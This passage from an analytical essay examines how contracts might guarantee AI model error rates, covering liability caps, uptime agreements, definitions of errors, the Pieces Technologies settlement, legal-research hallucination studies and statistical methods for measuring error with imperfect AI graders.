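where p is the price per summary, Δe is the rise in the error rate and L is the loss per undetected error. Here that is 12 × 0.50 / (0.03 × 40) = 5. The number of summaries cancels out, so a bigger customer is no better protected. A lower price makes things worse, because halving it to $0.25 also halves the time to two and a half months. New customers have the least protection, since OpenAI and AWS count only payments from before the problem arose. An insurer whose summaries deteriorated two months into the contract would have paid $100,000 and would reach the cap in 25 days.

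The cap limits the insurer's compensation more than it weakens the supplier's incentives. Serving the cheaper model for a year earns the supplier an extra $240,000. If the supplier risked a $600,000 bill for doing so, it would lose money on average whenever the chance of having to pay exceeded 40%. A capped promise could therefore still deter cheating if somebody measured the error rate well enough to prove the breach. OpenAI's exception for wilful misconduct might remove the cap if a supplier secretly served a cheaper model, but it would not help a buyer whose error rate rose because of a bad update made in good faith.

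### Uptime promises and service credits

Cloud suppliers make numerical promises about availability. Google Cloud promises 99.5% monthly uptime for most models in its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified in June 2026. The agreement defines "Error Rate" as the share of valid requests that return a code meaning the server failed, so a fluent summary with the wrong accident date counts as a success. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers AWS's service for selling access to AI models, defines errors equally narrowly.

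If the insurer sends requests around the clock and the service fails for one full day in a 30-day month, uptime falls to 96.7%. Either supplier would then credit 25% of the month's bill, or $12,500, against future bills. Neither would credit anything for 5,000 wrong summaries in a month with perfect uptime. AWS also makes credits the customer's only remedy for any "non-performance, or other failure by us to provide Amazon Bedrock", and it might argue that this wording covers bad output.

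Google also promises speed to customers who reserve capacity. Its target for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, is 60 tokens per second. A speed promise doesn't protect customers against a switch to a smaller model, which would probably be faster. Google Cloud generally excludes previews from these promises, and OpenAI's *Service Terms* contain no warranty for beta services.

The drafting of uptime agreements comes close to what an error-rate guarantee needs. They define the failure, the requests over which to count it, the period, the threshold and the credit for each shortfall. They also specify which logs the customer must send and by when, but those logs don't show whether a summary is wrong.

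### Should the supplier bear the risk?

A supplier sells the same model to the insurer and to a shop that uses it to write product descriptions, and cannot see what a mistake costs either customer. Covering the insurer's losses in full would add the $0.80 calculated earlier to the cost of each summary. The shop would not pay that, because its mistakes cost almost nothing. If the supplier charged all customers a single price that included cover, the shop would leave and the customers with the most to lose would stay.

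Customers also influence the error rate through the files and instructions they send. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's note from September 2026, reports that vendors raise this objection in negotiations and also argue that open-ended liability is out of proportion to their fees, particularly when damage surfaces long after delivery.

Another argument for the supplier is that a bad model update can raise the error rate for every customer on the same day, so signing up more customers does not spread the risk. If a thousand customers like the insurer each claimed up to the cap, the supplier would owe $600 million, which is everything they paid it in a year. Without a cap, it could owe even more.

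Morgan Lewis reports that when vendors use AI to produce software or reports, their customers argue that the vendor chose the model and is in the best position to test it. This argument applies only in part to a company that just sells access to a model. That company decides when to change the model and can test each version, but it never sees what a customer's claims handler, for example, does with the model's summary.

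The suppliers' promises about intellectual property weaken their argument about simultaneous losses. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all agree to defend customers against claims that their services infringe someone's rights, and none of them applies the fee-based cap to that promise. Anthropic's promise covers the data it used for training, so a single adverse ruling could affect every customer. To account for the customer's share of the blame, Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's inputs or changes to the outputs. A supplier could draft a promise about accuracy in the same way, but it would be harder to administer because a rights holder who sues identifies the alleged infringement, whereas no one identifies which 2,000 of the insurer's summaries are wrong.

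### When both sides can be careless

Economists call it double moral hazard when both sides' care affects the outcome and neither side can observe the other's. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross analysed this problem for product warranties in 1985. Without a warranty, the manufacturer has less reason to make the product well, but with a full warranty, the owner has less reason to look after it, so their model favours a partial warranty.

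In the insurer's case, suppose it can rescan blurred pages and label the documents in each file for $10,000 a month, and that the error rate would otherwise be one percentage point higher. The extra 1,000 errors would cost $40,000. The supplier spends $20,000 a month more on the promised model than on the cheaper one, which prevents $120,000 of losses. Now let the supplier pay a share s of the loss from every error:

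- The supplier keeps the better model if s × $120,000 is more than $20,000, so s must be above about 17%.
- The insurer prepares its files if (1 − s) × $40,000 is more than $10,000, so s must be below 75%.

Standard terms set s at zero. The insurer then has a full incentive to prepare its files, but the supplier risks only its reputation by using the cheaper model. The full $40 compensation considered earlier sets s at 100%, and the insurer would stop rescanning. An even split keeps both sides careful. Real cases are harder because care comes in degrees, and each side does somewhat less than it should when it bears all the burden of extra effort but gets only part of the benefit.

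Lawyers usually try to assign responsibility by cause instead of splitting every loss. Morgan Lewis proposes that the vendor be responsible for meeting the specification, using approved models and testing the result. The customer would be responsible for the data it supplies, any changes it makes after delivery, and decisions it makes without an agreed review. Under this division, the vendor is liable for a security flaw present in AI-written code at delivery, but the customer bears the risk of deploying the code in an untested environment.

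This division makes sense for software that both sides can inspect. It is harder to apply when a summary omits an allergy recorded on a badly scanned page, because the scan and the model may both have contributed. Morgan Lewis suggests correcting or redoing the work as the first remedy, but that requires someone to know which summaries are wrong.

### What changes when the product is an agent

Suppliers sell AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making payments with little supervision, on much the same terms. Faegre Drinker argues that these terms undermine the reason for buying agents, because an agent saves money only if nobody has to check each step. It suggests that the vendor should run the agent itself and sell the finished work, as an outsourcing company does. The contract would set measures of quality, timeliness and throughput, with remedies if the vendor fell short, and the vendor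 would have to deal with any downtime itself.

For vendors that refuse this role, Faegre Drinker suggests adding error rates, accuracy rates and turnaround times to the ordinary software contract, along with tools for auditing and monitoring the agent. Where such rates are hard to calculate, the parties could measure savings against past spending. Faegre Drinker acknowledges that this does not solve the accuracy problem. In the running example, if the supplier switches to the cheaper model, the insurer still spends $50,000 a month on summaries, so the measured saving does not change, but the insurer's losses from errors rise by $120,000.

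Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes further terms. A "kill switch" lets the customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. A retraining window requires the vendor to update or retrain a faulty model within a set time. In shadow mode, the agent runs alongside the existing process without affecting live decisions until the customer has validated it. A kill switch is of little use to a customer that hasn't noticed the errors. Shadow mode would help the insurer most, because the insurer could compare a new model with the old one on the same files before relying on it.

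Sellers are getting the opposite advice. *AI Model Updates* (2026), the research firm Gartner's guidance for technology chief executives, recommends contracts that treat "behavioral drift" as a natural characteristic of AI rather than a breach of warranty. It also recommends that sellers set separate liability caps for decisions that agents make and require customers to review critical outputs. Many of these sellers build their products on another company's model. A software firm that promised the insurer a 2% error rate but bought its model on Anthropic's standard terms would have to cover the losses itself.

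Even so, the proposed exception is far too wide. Gartner defines drift as outputs diverging from the behaviour originally tested and expected. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% fits that definition whether it comes from unusual files, an update to the underlying model or a deliberate switch to a cheaper one. The exception could therefore cancel any error-rate guarantee in the same contract. Gartner also tells sellers to test outputs continually to detect drift, which supports the buyers' argument that the seller can watch for it.

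Alongside its documentation warranty, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives customers a limited right to terminate after an update. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who has five business days to give notice of termination. It is unclear whether a higher error rate counts as such a reduction, and the five days start only when OpenAI sends its notice. A fairer drift clause would hold the seller responsible for changes in the model but not for changes in the customer's files. The parties would have to tell the two causes apart to apply that clause, but in the insurer's bad winter the harder files alone produced the same 5% error rate as the cheaper model.

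## Defining an error so that two people would count the same ones

The insurer and its supplier have to agree on what they are counting before they can argue about why the error rate rose. Medical researchers have not yet agreed on this. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, gives no combined hallucination rate, partly because the publications define "hallucination" (roughly, a confident but unsupported statement) in different ways. A contract has to specify what counts as wrong, how much severity matters, whether to count sentences, documents or finished tasks, and which inputs to include. It also needs rules for refusals and for errors that a human reviewer catches.

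### One summary, several error rates

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist, and the supplier's model turns the claim file into a summary of ten sentences. The summary has four faults:

- The accident date is 12 March instead of 21 March, although the policy covers both dates.
- One sentence describes the driver as tired, which is a guess based on a long shift.
- Another correctly reports that the driver admitted fault, but cites the police report instead of the driver's letter.
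- The cyclist's old back injury, which would lower the payment, is missing.

| What counts as an error | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Sentence | 10% |
| False, unsupported or wrongly sourced statements | Sentence | 30% |
| The same, but only if they would change the payment | Summary | 0% |
| Any fault, including omissions | Summary | 100% |

Omissions are the worst fault, but counting bad sentences misses them because they don't appear in any sentence. They can also outnumber hallucinations. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians assessed 30 summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Of their answers to questions about content, 15.6% reported missing information and 3.1% reported a hallucination. A supplier that had promised a hallucination rate below 4% would have met that promise despite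 the omissions. To make omissions countable, the insurer has to list the facts that every summary must contain, such as earlier injuries.

Unsupported statements are harder to define, because a useful summary draws some conclusions that its source doesn't state. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) used an AI grader to check medical notes based on 100 conversations between doctors and patients. The hallucination rate was 35.2% when the grader applied a literal standard and 9.1% when it accepted reasonable clinical inferences. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The two lower rates are close, but the grader and the humans may have objected to different claims, and a contract needs them to object to the same ones.

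The unit matters as much as the list of faults. If each sentence has an independent chance e of being wrong, the share of n-sentence summaries with at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 2% of sentences contain an error and each summary has ten sentences, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. A supplier that promises "2% errors" and means sentences could deliver nine times as many faulty summaries as an insurer expects if it reads the promise as 2% of summaries. Errors tend to cluster in difficult files, which would lower the 18% somewhat.

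For an agent, the natural unit is the finished task, and the definition also has to cover harmful actions. An agent that pays the cyclist before a claims handler has approved the payment has made an error, even if the amount is right. Such errors are fairly easy to count because the payment system keeps a log.

Severity grades stop a wrong date from counting as much as a missing injury, but they require another judgement. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations at a Japanese hospital, 10 of them "major" because they affected diagnosis or treatment. In a US pilot described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), doctors judged that 88% of 100 summaries had no potential for harm and that 1% were likely to cause moderate harm. The pilot's "error rate" could be 12% if it includes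 every summary with any potential for harm, or 1% if it includes only those likely to cause moderate harm. The insurer can define a major error more clearly than a hospital can, for example as one that would change a payment by more than $100. It should still record minor errors, since they may be the first sign that the supplier has switched models.

### Refusals, reviewers and reference documents

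The buyer notices a refusal at once, unlike a wrong summary. If refusals count as errors, the supplier has a reason to make the model guess. If they don't count, the supplier can lower its error rate by having the model refuse the difficult files. It is simpler to treat refusals separately, charge no fee for a refused file, and limit how many files the model may refuse.

Whether to count an error that was caught can depend on who caught it. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested an AI agent on simulated patients. The agent invented 728 patient statements or measurements, and an automated filter blocked 532 of them (73%). If the filter belongs to the supplier, it is fair to count only the inventions that get past it. But the filter looks better if the contract counts inventions than if it counts cases, because the inventions it missed still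 affected the diagnosis in 70% of the cases.

The contract should count errors in the summary as the supplier delivered it, before the insurer's claims handlers correct it. If it counts only the errors the handlers miss, careful checking by the insurer makes the supplier look better and reduces what the supplier owes. The handlers' corrections are also a poor measure of quality. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors at the New York hospital group edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, yet the senior doctors who reviewed them found more errors in the AI versions.

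The parties also have to name the documents that determine the right answer. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automated checker flagged 606 statements as errors. Fifty of these flags came from conflicts between sources and 37 from differences between versions of the guidelines, so about one in seven depended on which document was authoritative. An insurer that changes its policy wording every January would likewise need to specify which version applies.

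Some files, such as those with illegible pages, don't belong in the count. The parties should exclude them before anyone has seen the summaries. Otherwise the supplier can look for a bad scan in every file where its model failed.

### The Pieces Technologies case

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company that sells hospitals AI-written summaries of patients' conditions, announced that its software had drafted more than a million of them. It reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% and said it "contractually guarantees" the low rate. The insurer wants this kind of promise, but Pieces did not explain in the announcement what made a hallucination severe. It gave "human-in-the-loop supervision" as one reason for the low rate, so the figure may be the rate for the software together with the people who corrected it.

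The announcement also gave the rate as "<.001", or 0.1%. According to the Texas attorney general, Pieces also advertised a rate below 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%, which has the same digits but is a hundred times lower. A million summaries would contain fewer than 1,000 severe hallucinations at the first rate and fewer than 10 at the second.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. His office alleged in its press release (2024) that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been using the product. Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said it had reported its rate accurately, using a severity scale it had spent several years developing because the industry had none.

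Pieces accepted the settlement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance", without admitting fault. For five years, the company must clearly disclose what the accuracy metrics in its marketing mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) lists other terms, including a ban on unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and a duty to warn customers about harmful uses the company knows of or could reasonably discover. Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement imposed none. After one year, Pieces can ask the attorney general to end the settlement.

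Paxton's office did not publish a corrected rate with its announcement. Investigators may have found more hallucinations than Pieces had, or they may have counted more of them as severe. A hospital trying to enforce the guarantee would have faced the same uncertainty, because the seller had written the severity scale. It would also have needed to check several hundred thousand summaries to confirm a rate that low. An outside auditor who has to use the seller's scale can confirm how many errors fit the seller's definitions, but not whether those definitions include the right errors.

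### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI tool delivered "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, a narrower claim than it seemed because it covered only the citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the tool and two Thomson Reuters products on about 200 legal questions, which they had registered publicly beforehand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said.

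The same answer can be a hallucination under one definition and not under the other. When asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI attributed a real case to that judge. The citation led to a genuine document, so it was hallucination-free by LexisNexis' definition. At Thomson Reuters, one executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any plausible answer that was completely false.

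| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete (a refusal or no sources) | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |

The last row is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same error rate if incomplete answers are counted in the denominator, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is more than twice as high if they are excluded. That tool drew only on Thomson Reuters' in-house practice articles, so many of the questions probably fell outside its material. LexisNexis advertised the accuracy row in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), since Lexis+ AI scored more than three times as high as Ask Practical Law AI on that measure.

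Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for a mistake. If every word carried the same risk as in Lexis+ AI's answers, about 31% of answers of Westlaw's length would contain an error. Length therefore explains less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

A Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that searching legal databases before answering reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that this claim concerned Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which the Stanford researchers had not tested at first. Thomson Reuters had refused them access three times. When they were able to test it, they found that it hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two tools.

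These results describe products from the spring of 2024. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three newer legal tools, ChatGPT and human lawyers on 210 questions. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the AI products scored 79% to 81% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. Vals AI graded citations separately, so the remaining 20% or so is not comparable with the hallucination rates above. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

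beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the 2024 results appear to concern older versions of the products, but also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. One bad brief is no evidence of an error rate.

### When experts disagree

Magesh and colleagues also checked whether another person would count the same errors. They gave 48 answers to a fourth person who had only their written instructions and had not discussed the grading with the other three. The new labels matched the old ones for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%).

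Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each reject 2% of summaries at random will agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The κ for the legal answers was 0.77. The median between pairs of Deschepper's clinicians was 0.36, even though they had a manual and 94 detailed questions. They agreed far more about layout than about content, and least about medication. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but not on the discharge list, and the model labelled it "unchanged". The clinicians disagreed about whether that was a hallucination.

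Suppose two reviewers read the insurer's summaries, and each rejects 2% of those from the promised model and 5% of those from the cheaper one. The share counted as wrong then depends on how often they reject the same summaries and on whether one rejection is enough.

| | Promised model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.77, both reviewers object | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| κ = 0.77, at least one objects | 2.5% | 6.1% |
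| κ = 0.36, both reviewers object | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| κ = 0.36, at least one objects | 3.3% | 8.0% |

At the clinicians' level of agreement, the cheaper model stays within a promised 2% error limit if both reviewers have to object, while the promised model exceeds it if one objection is enough. The calculation is only illustrative, since Deschepper's κ combines layout and content questions and her clinicians found many more faults. But it shows why the parties have to fix the voting rule in the contract before they set the error limit.

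Disagreement about what counts as an error also means that even a flawless model would have some measured errors. The clinicians interpreted the phrase "show temporary medication" in their instructions differently, so they disagreed even about some output that was not incorrect. Under such instructions, a promised error rate of 1 in 100,000 would be meaningless.

To reduce disagreement over what counts as an error, the insurer and the supplier could each have a reviewer mark the same few hundred summaries before signing, using only the draft definition, and then rewrite the definition wherever the reviewers differ. Some borderline cases will remain, and a vote can settle those. Abridge, which sells AI software for clinical notes, uses a similar majority test in its severity scale. It rates an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that the claim would probably harm a patient's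 care or could well lead to substantial harm.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Reviewers no longer disagree about what counts as an error when a computer can apply the definition. To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks whether every step follows from the rules. The buyer and the supplier can run the same file and get the same result. Because the buyer can do this before paying, an error-rate guarantee adds little.

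A program can similarly check parts of a claim-file summary by comparing the accident date, the policy number and the amount claimed with the insurer's database. The contract could set a strict error limit for those fields and a looser one for omissions and inferences, which need human reviewers.

A proof checker cannot establish that the theorem is the one the buyer had in mind. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so in Lean's natural-number arithmetic 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose a bank asks for a proof that no account can be overdrawn, and somebody defines the balance as deposits minus withdrawals in natural numbers. The proof is trivial and correct, but customers can still overdraw.

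Code with agreed tests has the same weakness. Suppose the insurer orders a program to calculate payments under a policy with a $10,000 limit and a $1,000 deductible. The policy applies the limit first, so a loss of $12,000 leads to a payment of $9,000. The specification mistakenly applies the deductible first, which leads to a payment of $10,000. If the parties based their tests on the specification, the program passes them all and overpays every claim of $11,000 or more by $1,000. The supplier has kept its promise, and the insurer bears the loss if it wrote the specification. To prevent this, someone who knows the policy has to check the specification, but that is one document rather than 100,000 outputs.

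## Measuring the rate from a sample with an imperfect grader

No program can check most of a claim-file summary, so the insurer has to estimate the error rate by having a person or another AI model grade a sample. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is small or because the grader makes mistakes. Grading more summaries fixes only the first problem. When the promised error rate is low, the grader's mistakes are usually the bigger problem, and an AI grader is then more useful for choosing which summaries an expert should read than for estimating the error rate.

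### How many checks a perfect grader would need

Suppose the grader is always right and the insurer picks summaries at random. If a share p of all summaries is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Under the "rule of three", an insurer that finds no errors in n checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If it checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, it can therefore conclude only that the rate is below about 10%.

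Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors, or $30,000 at $10 each. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000, the figure that Texas said Pieces Technologies had advertised, takes about 300,000 such checks and $3 million. The insurer would have to check every summary for three months. A model that averages one error in 100,000 summaries would fail this test 95% of the time, because 300,000 of its summaries would contain three errors on average. To have a 74% chance of passing, the supplier would need a model that averages one error in a million.

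For the 2% promise, the insurer doesn't expect a clean sample, since even the promised model makes errors. It wants to know whether the rate is 2% or something worse. Let p₀ be the promised rate and p₁ the worse one. If the insurer accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest supplier and wants an 80% chance of catching the worse rate (a "power" of 80%), the usual approximation is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

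where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

| Rate to tell apart from 2% | Checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 190 | $1,900 |
| 3% | about 1,400 | $14,000 |
| 2.5% | about 5,200 | $52,000 |

The insurer can afford to detect a switch to the cheaper model, but detecting a rise to 2.5% would cost more than the $50,000 it pays for the summaries. Because errors come in whole numbers, a practical version of the first test is to check 200 summaries and treat eight or more errors as a breach. An honest supplier would fail this test 4.9% of the time, and a supplier using the cheaper model would fail it 79% of the time. If tested every month, an honest supplier would fail about once in 20 months, and the payment rule has to allow for this.

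A contract that requires the supplier to prove compliance is much stricter than one that requires the buyer to prove a breach, even if both set the same maximum error rate. If the limit is 2%, 14 or more errors in a sample of 400 would be good evidence that the rate is above it, and 3 or fewer would be good evidence that the rate is below it. Anything from 4 to 13 errors proves neither, and a model with an error rate of exactly 2% would fall in that range 93% of the time.

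### When the grader makes mistakes

Instead of paying experts, the insurer could have an AI model grade all 100,000 summaries. Suppose this grader flags 80% of the wrong summaries (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passes 97% of the right ones (a specificity of 0.97). If the true error rate is 2%, the grader's results for the month would be as follows.

| | Wrong summaries | Right summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
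| Delivered | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 2,940 | 4,540 |

The grader reports an error rate of 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, and 65% of its flags are false. It would flag 3% of the summaries from a flawless model, so even that model would appear to exceed the promised 2% error rate.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it for screening tests:

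true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77 = 2%, which is the true rate. But the insurer has to know how accurate its grader is, and small mistakes in estimating that accuracy change the result a great deal.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
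| 0.80 | 0.98 | 3.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.8% |

Changing the assumed specificity by one percentage point changes the estimated error rate by 1.3 points, while changing the assumed sensitivity by ten points changes it by only about 0.3. Specificity matters more because it applies to the correct summaries, which outnumber the wrong ones 49 to 1. From the same 4,540 flags and the same sensitivity, the supplier could argue for an error rate of 0.7% by assuming that the grader wrongly flags 4% of correct summaries, and the insurer could argue for 3.3% by assuming that it wrongly flags 2%.

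Experts would have to check about 4,500 correct summaries, at a cost of $45,000, to measure the specificity to within half a point. The corrected error rate would still be uncertain by about 0.6 points. If the insurer ignored the AI grader and counted the errors the experts found, it would know the rate to within 0.4 points.

Most AI graders have been calibrated much less thoroughly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The specificity comes from 94 pairs, of which the model got 91 right, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. That was precise enough for the study, but if the insurer knew its own grader's accuracy no more precisely, a flagged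 rate of 4.5% would be compatible with any true rate from zero to about 4%.

Grader error therefore limits the measurement when the share of correct outputs that the grader wrongly flags approaches the promised error rate. At a promised rate of 1 in 100,000, even a grader that wrongly flags one correct summary in 1,000 produces about 100 false flags for every real error. Measuring that false-flag rate to within half the promised error rate would take about 150 million checks. A second expert could reread each flagged summary and remove most of the false flags, but would not find the errors that the first grader missed.

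*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a promised limit. The test tightens the pass mark to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the insurer has expert labels for 400 summaries, eight of which contain errors, and machine grades for the whole month. To certify a rate below 2%, the test would require the grader to flag less than about 3.1% of summaries, but the grader would falsely flag 3% even if the model were flawless. Feng and colleagues call the disadvantage of having to estimate the grader's accuracy the "Oracle Gap". They illustrate their method with a limit of 25%, where false flags matter much less.

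### Combining expert and machine labels

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the experts' error rate and uses the machine grades only to adjust it. Experts check a random sample, and the machine grades both that sample and everything else:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (machine's rate overall − machine's rate in the sample)

Suppose the experts find errors in 2.0% of their sample, and the machine flags 4.5% of the same summaries but 5.5% of the whole month's. The sample was probably a little easier than the month as a whole, so the estimate should rise. If λ is 0.35, it becomes 2.0% + 0.35 × (5.5% − 4.5%) = 2.35%. Subtracting one machine rate from the other cancels out the machine's tendency to flag too much, so the insurer does not need to know its specificity. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right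 on average for any fixed λ, even with a biased grader, so the choice of λ affects only the precision.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same labels. The first four rows below apply their formulas to the insurer's grader, with a true rate of 2%, 400 expert labels and unlimited machine grades.

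| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.35) | ±1.2 points |
| Experts check extra flagged summaries | ±0.8 points |

Adding free machine grades makes the estimate worse in two of the rows. With the best λ, they help about as much as 150 extra expert checks would. The gain is small because the grader's flags are mostly false, and it shrinks further on harder tasks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot answers with people's and found 68.34% agreement and a correlation of 0.18. At that correlation, unlimited machine labels would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 3%.

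In the last row, the insurer uses the machine grades to choose which summaries the experts check. The experts read about 100 of the 4,540 flagged summaries and 300 of the 95,460 others, and the insurer weights each group's error rate by the group's size. Flagged summaries make up less than 5% of the total but get a quarter of the checks, because the experts' verdicts on them are the hardest to predict. The margin is less reliable than it looks, because the 300 unflagged summaries contain only about one error, and each one found adds 0.3 points to the estimate. This is still the best use of $4,000 in the table.

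*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. Its method estimates the failure rate and the grader's accuracy together, and keeps the accuracy within a range that the expert labels make plausible. This cut the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods, and by up to 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the grader's confidence. The biggest gains came when expert labels were scarce. In exchange for the lower error, the estimates are slightly biased, and the losing side in a contract dispute would probably object to that.

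All these methods assume that the sample follows a plan. If an insurer sends its experts whichever summaries look suspicious, without recording how it chose them, it cannot correct the estimated rate for that selection afterwards. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to cases where earlier answers influence what people judge next, but it is designed to rank models.

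### How accurate graders are on hard tasks

Whether machine grading beats expert labels depends on the grading model and the task. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat the same number of human labels used directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier comparison, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. By their formula, the insurer's grader would need a specificity of just over 99% to beat the same number of human labels at a 2% error rate.

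Work whose value experts dispute is among the hardest to grade. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so this result is only weak evidence of skill. None of the other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did clearly better than chance.

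To produce the human labels, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score the proposals again. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence but only 49% for all judgments. The benchmark keeps only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. A grader working under a contract could not drop the other cases, so 77% probably overestimates how well experts would do.

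Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A contract that uses such a grader should require running both orders, which would partly correct the problem. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the people and the model both had too little to work with, since the people spent about ten minutes per proposal and the model used few tokens and could not search the web. The objection seems partly right, because Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly. *LigBench* (2026) reports better results on a related task. Its AI grader agreed with PhD-level researchers on 71% to 79% of 100 pairs of research ideas, depending on whether the criterion was soundness, contribution or overall quality.

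Comparing a summary with its file is easier than judging a research proposal, so these scores are more relevant to contracts for analysis or advice than to contracts for summaries. If a grader for such work had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 each, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula would be 0.2, so the correction would multiply any sampling error in the flagged rate by five.

A grader can also miss defects in work that looks routine. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Applying the rule of three to the automatic check's result would have put the share of faulty conversations below 3%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would not have fixed the estimate, because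 with no flags it gives zero or a negative number.

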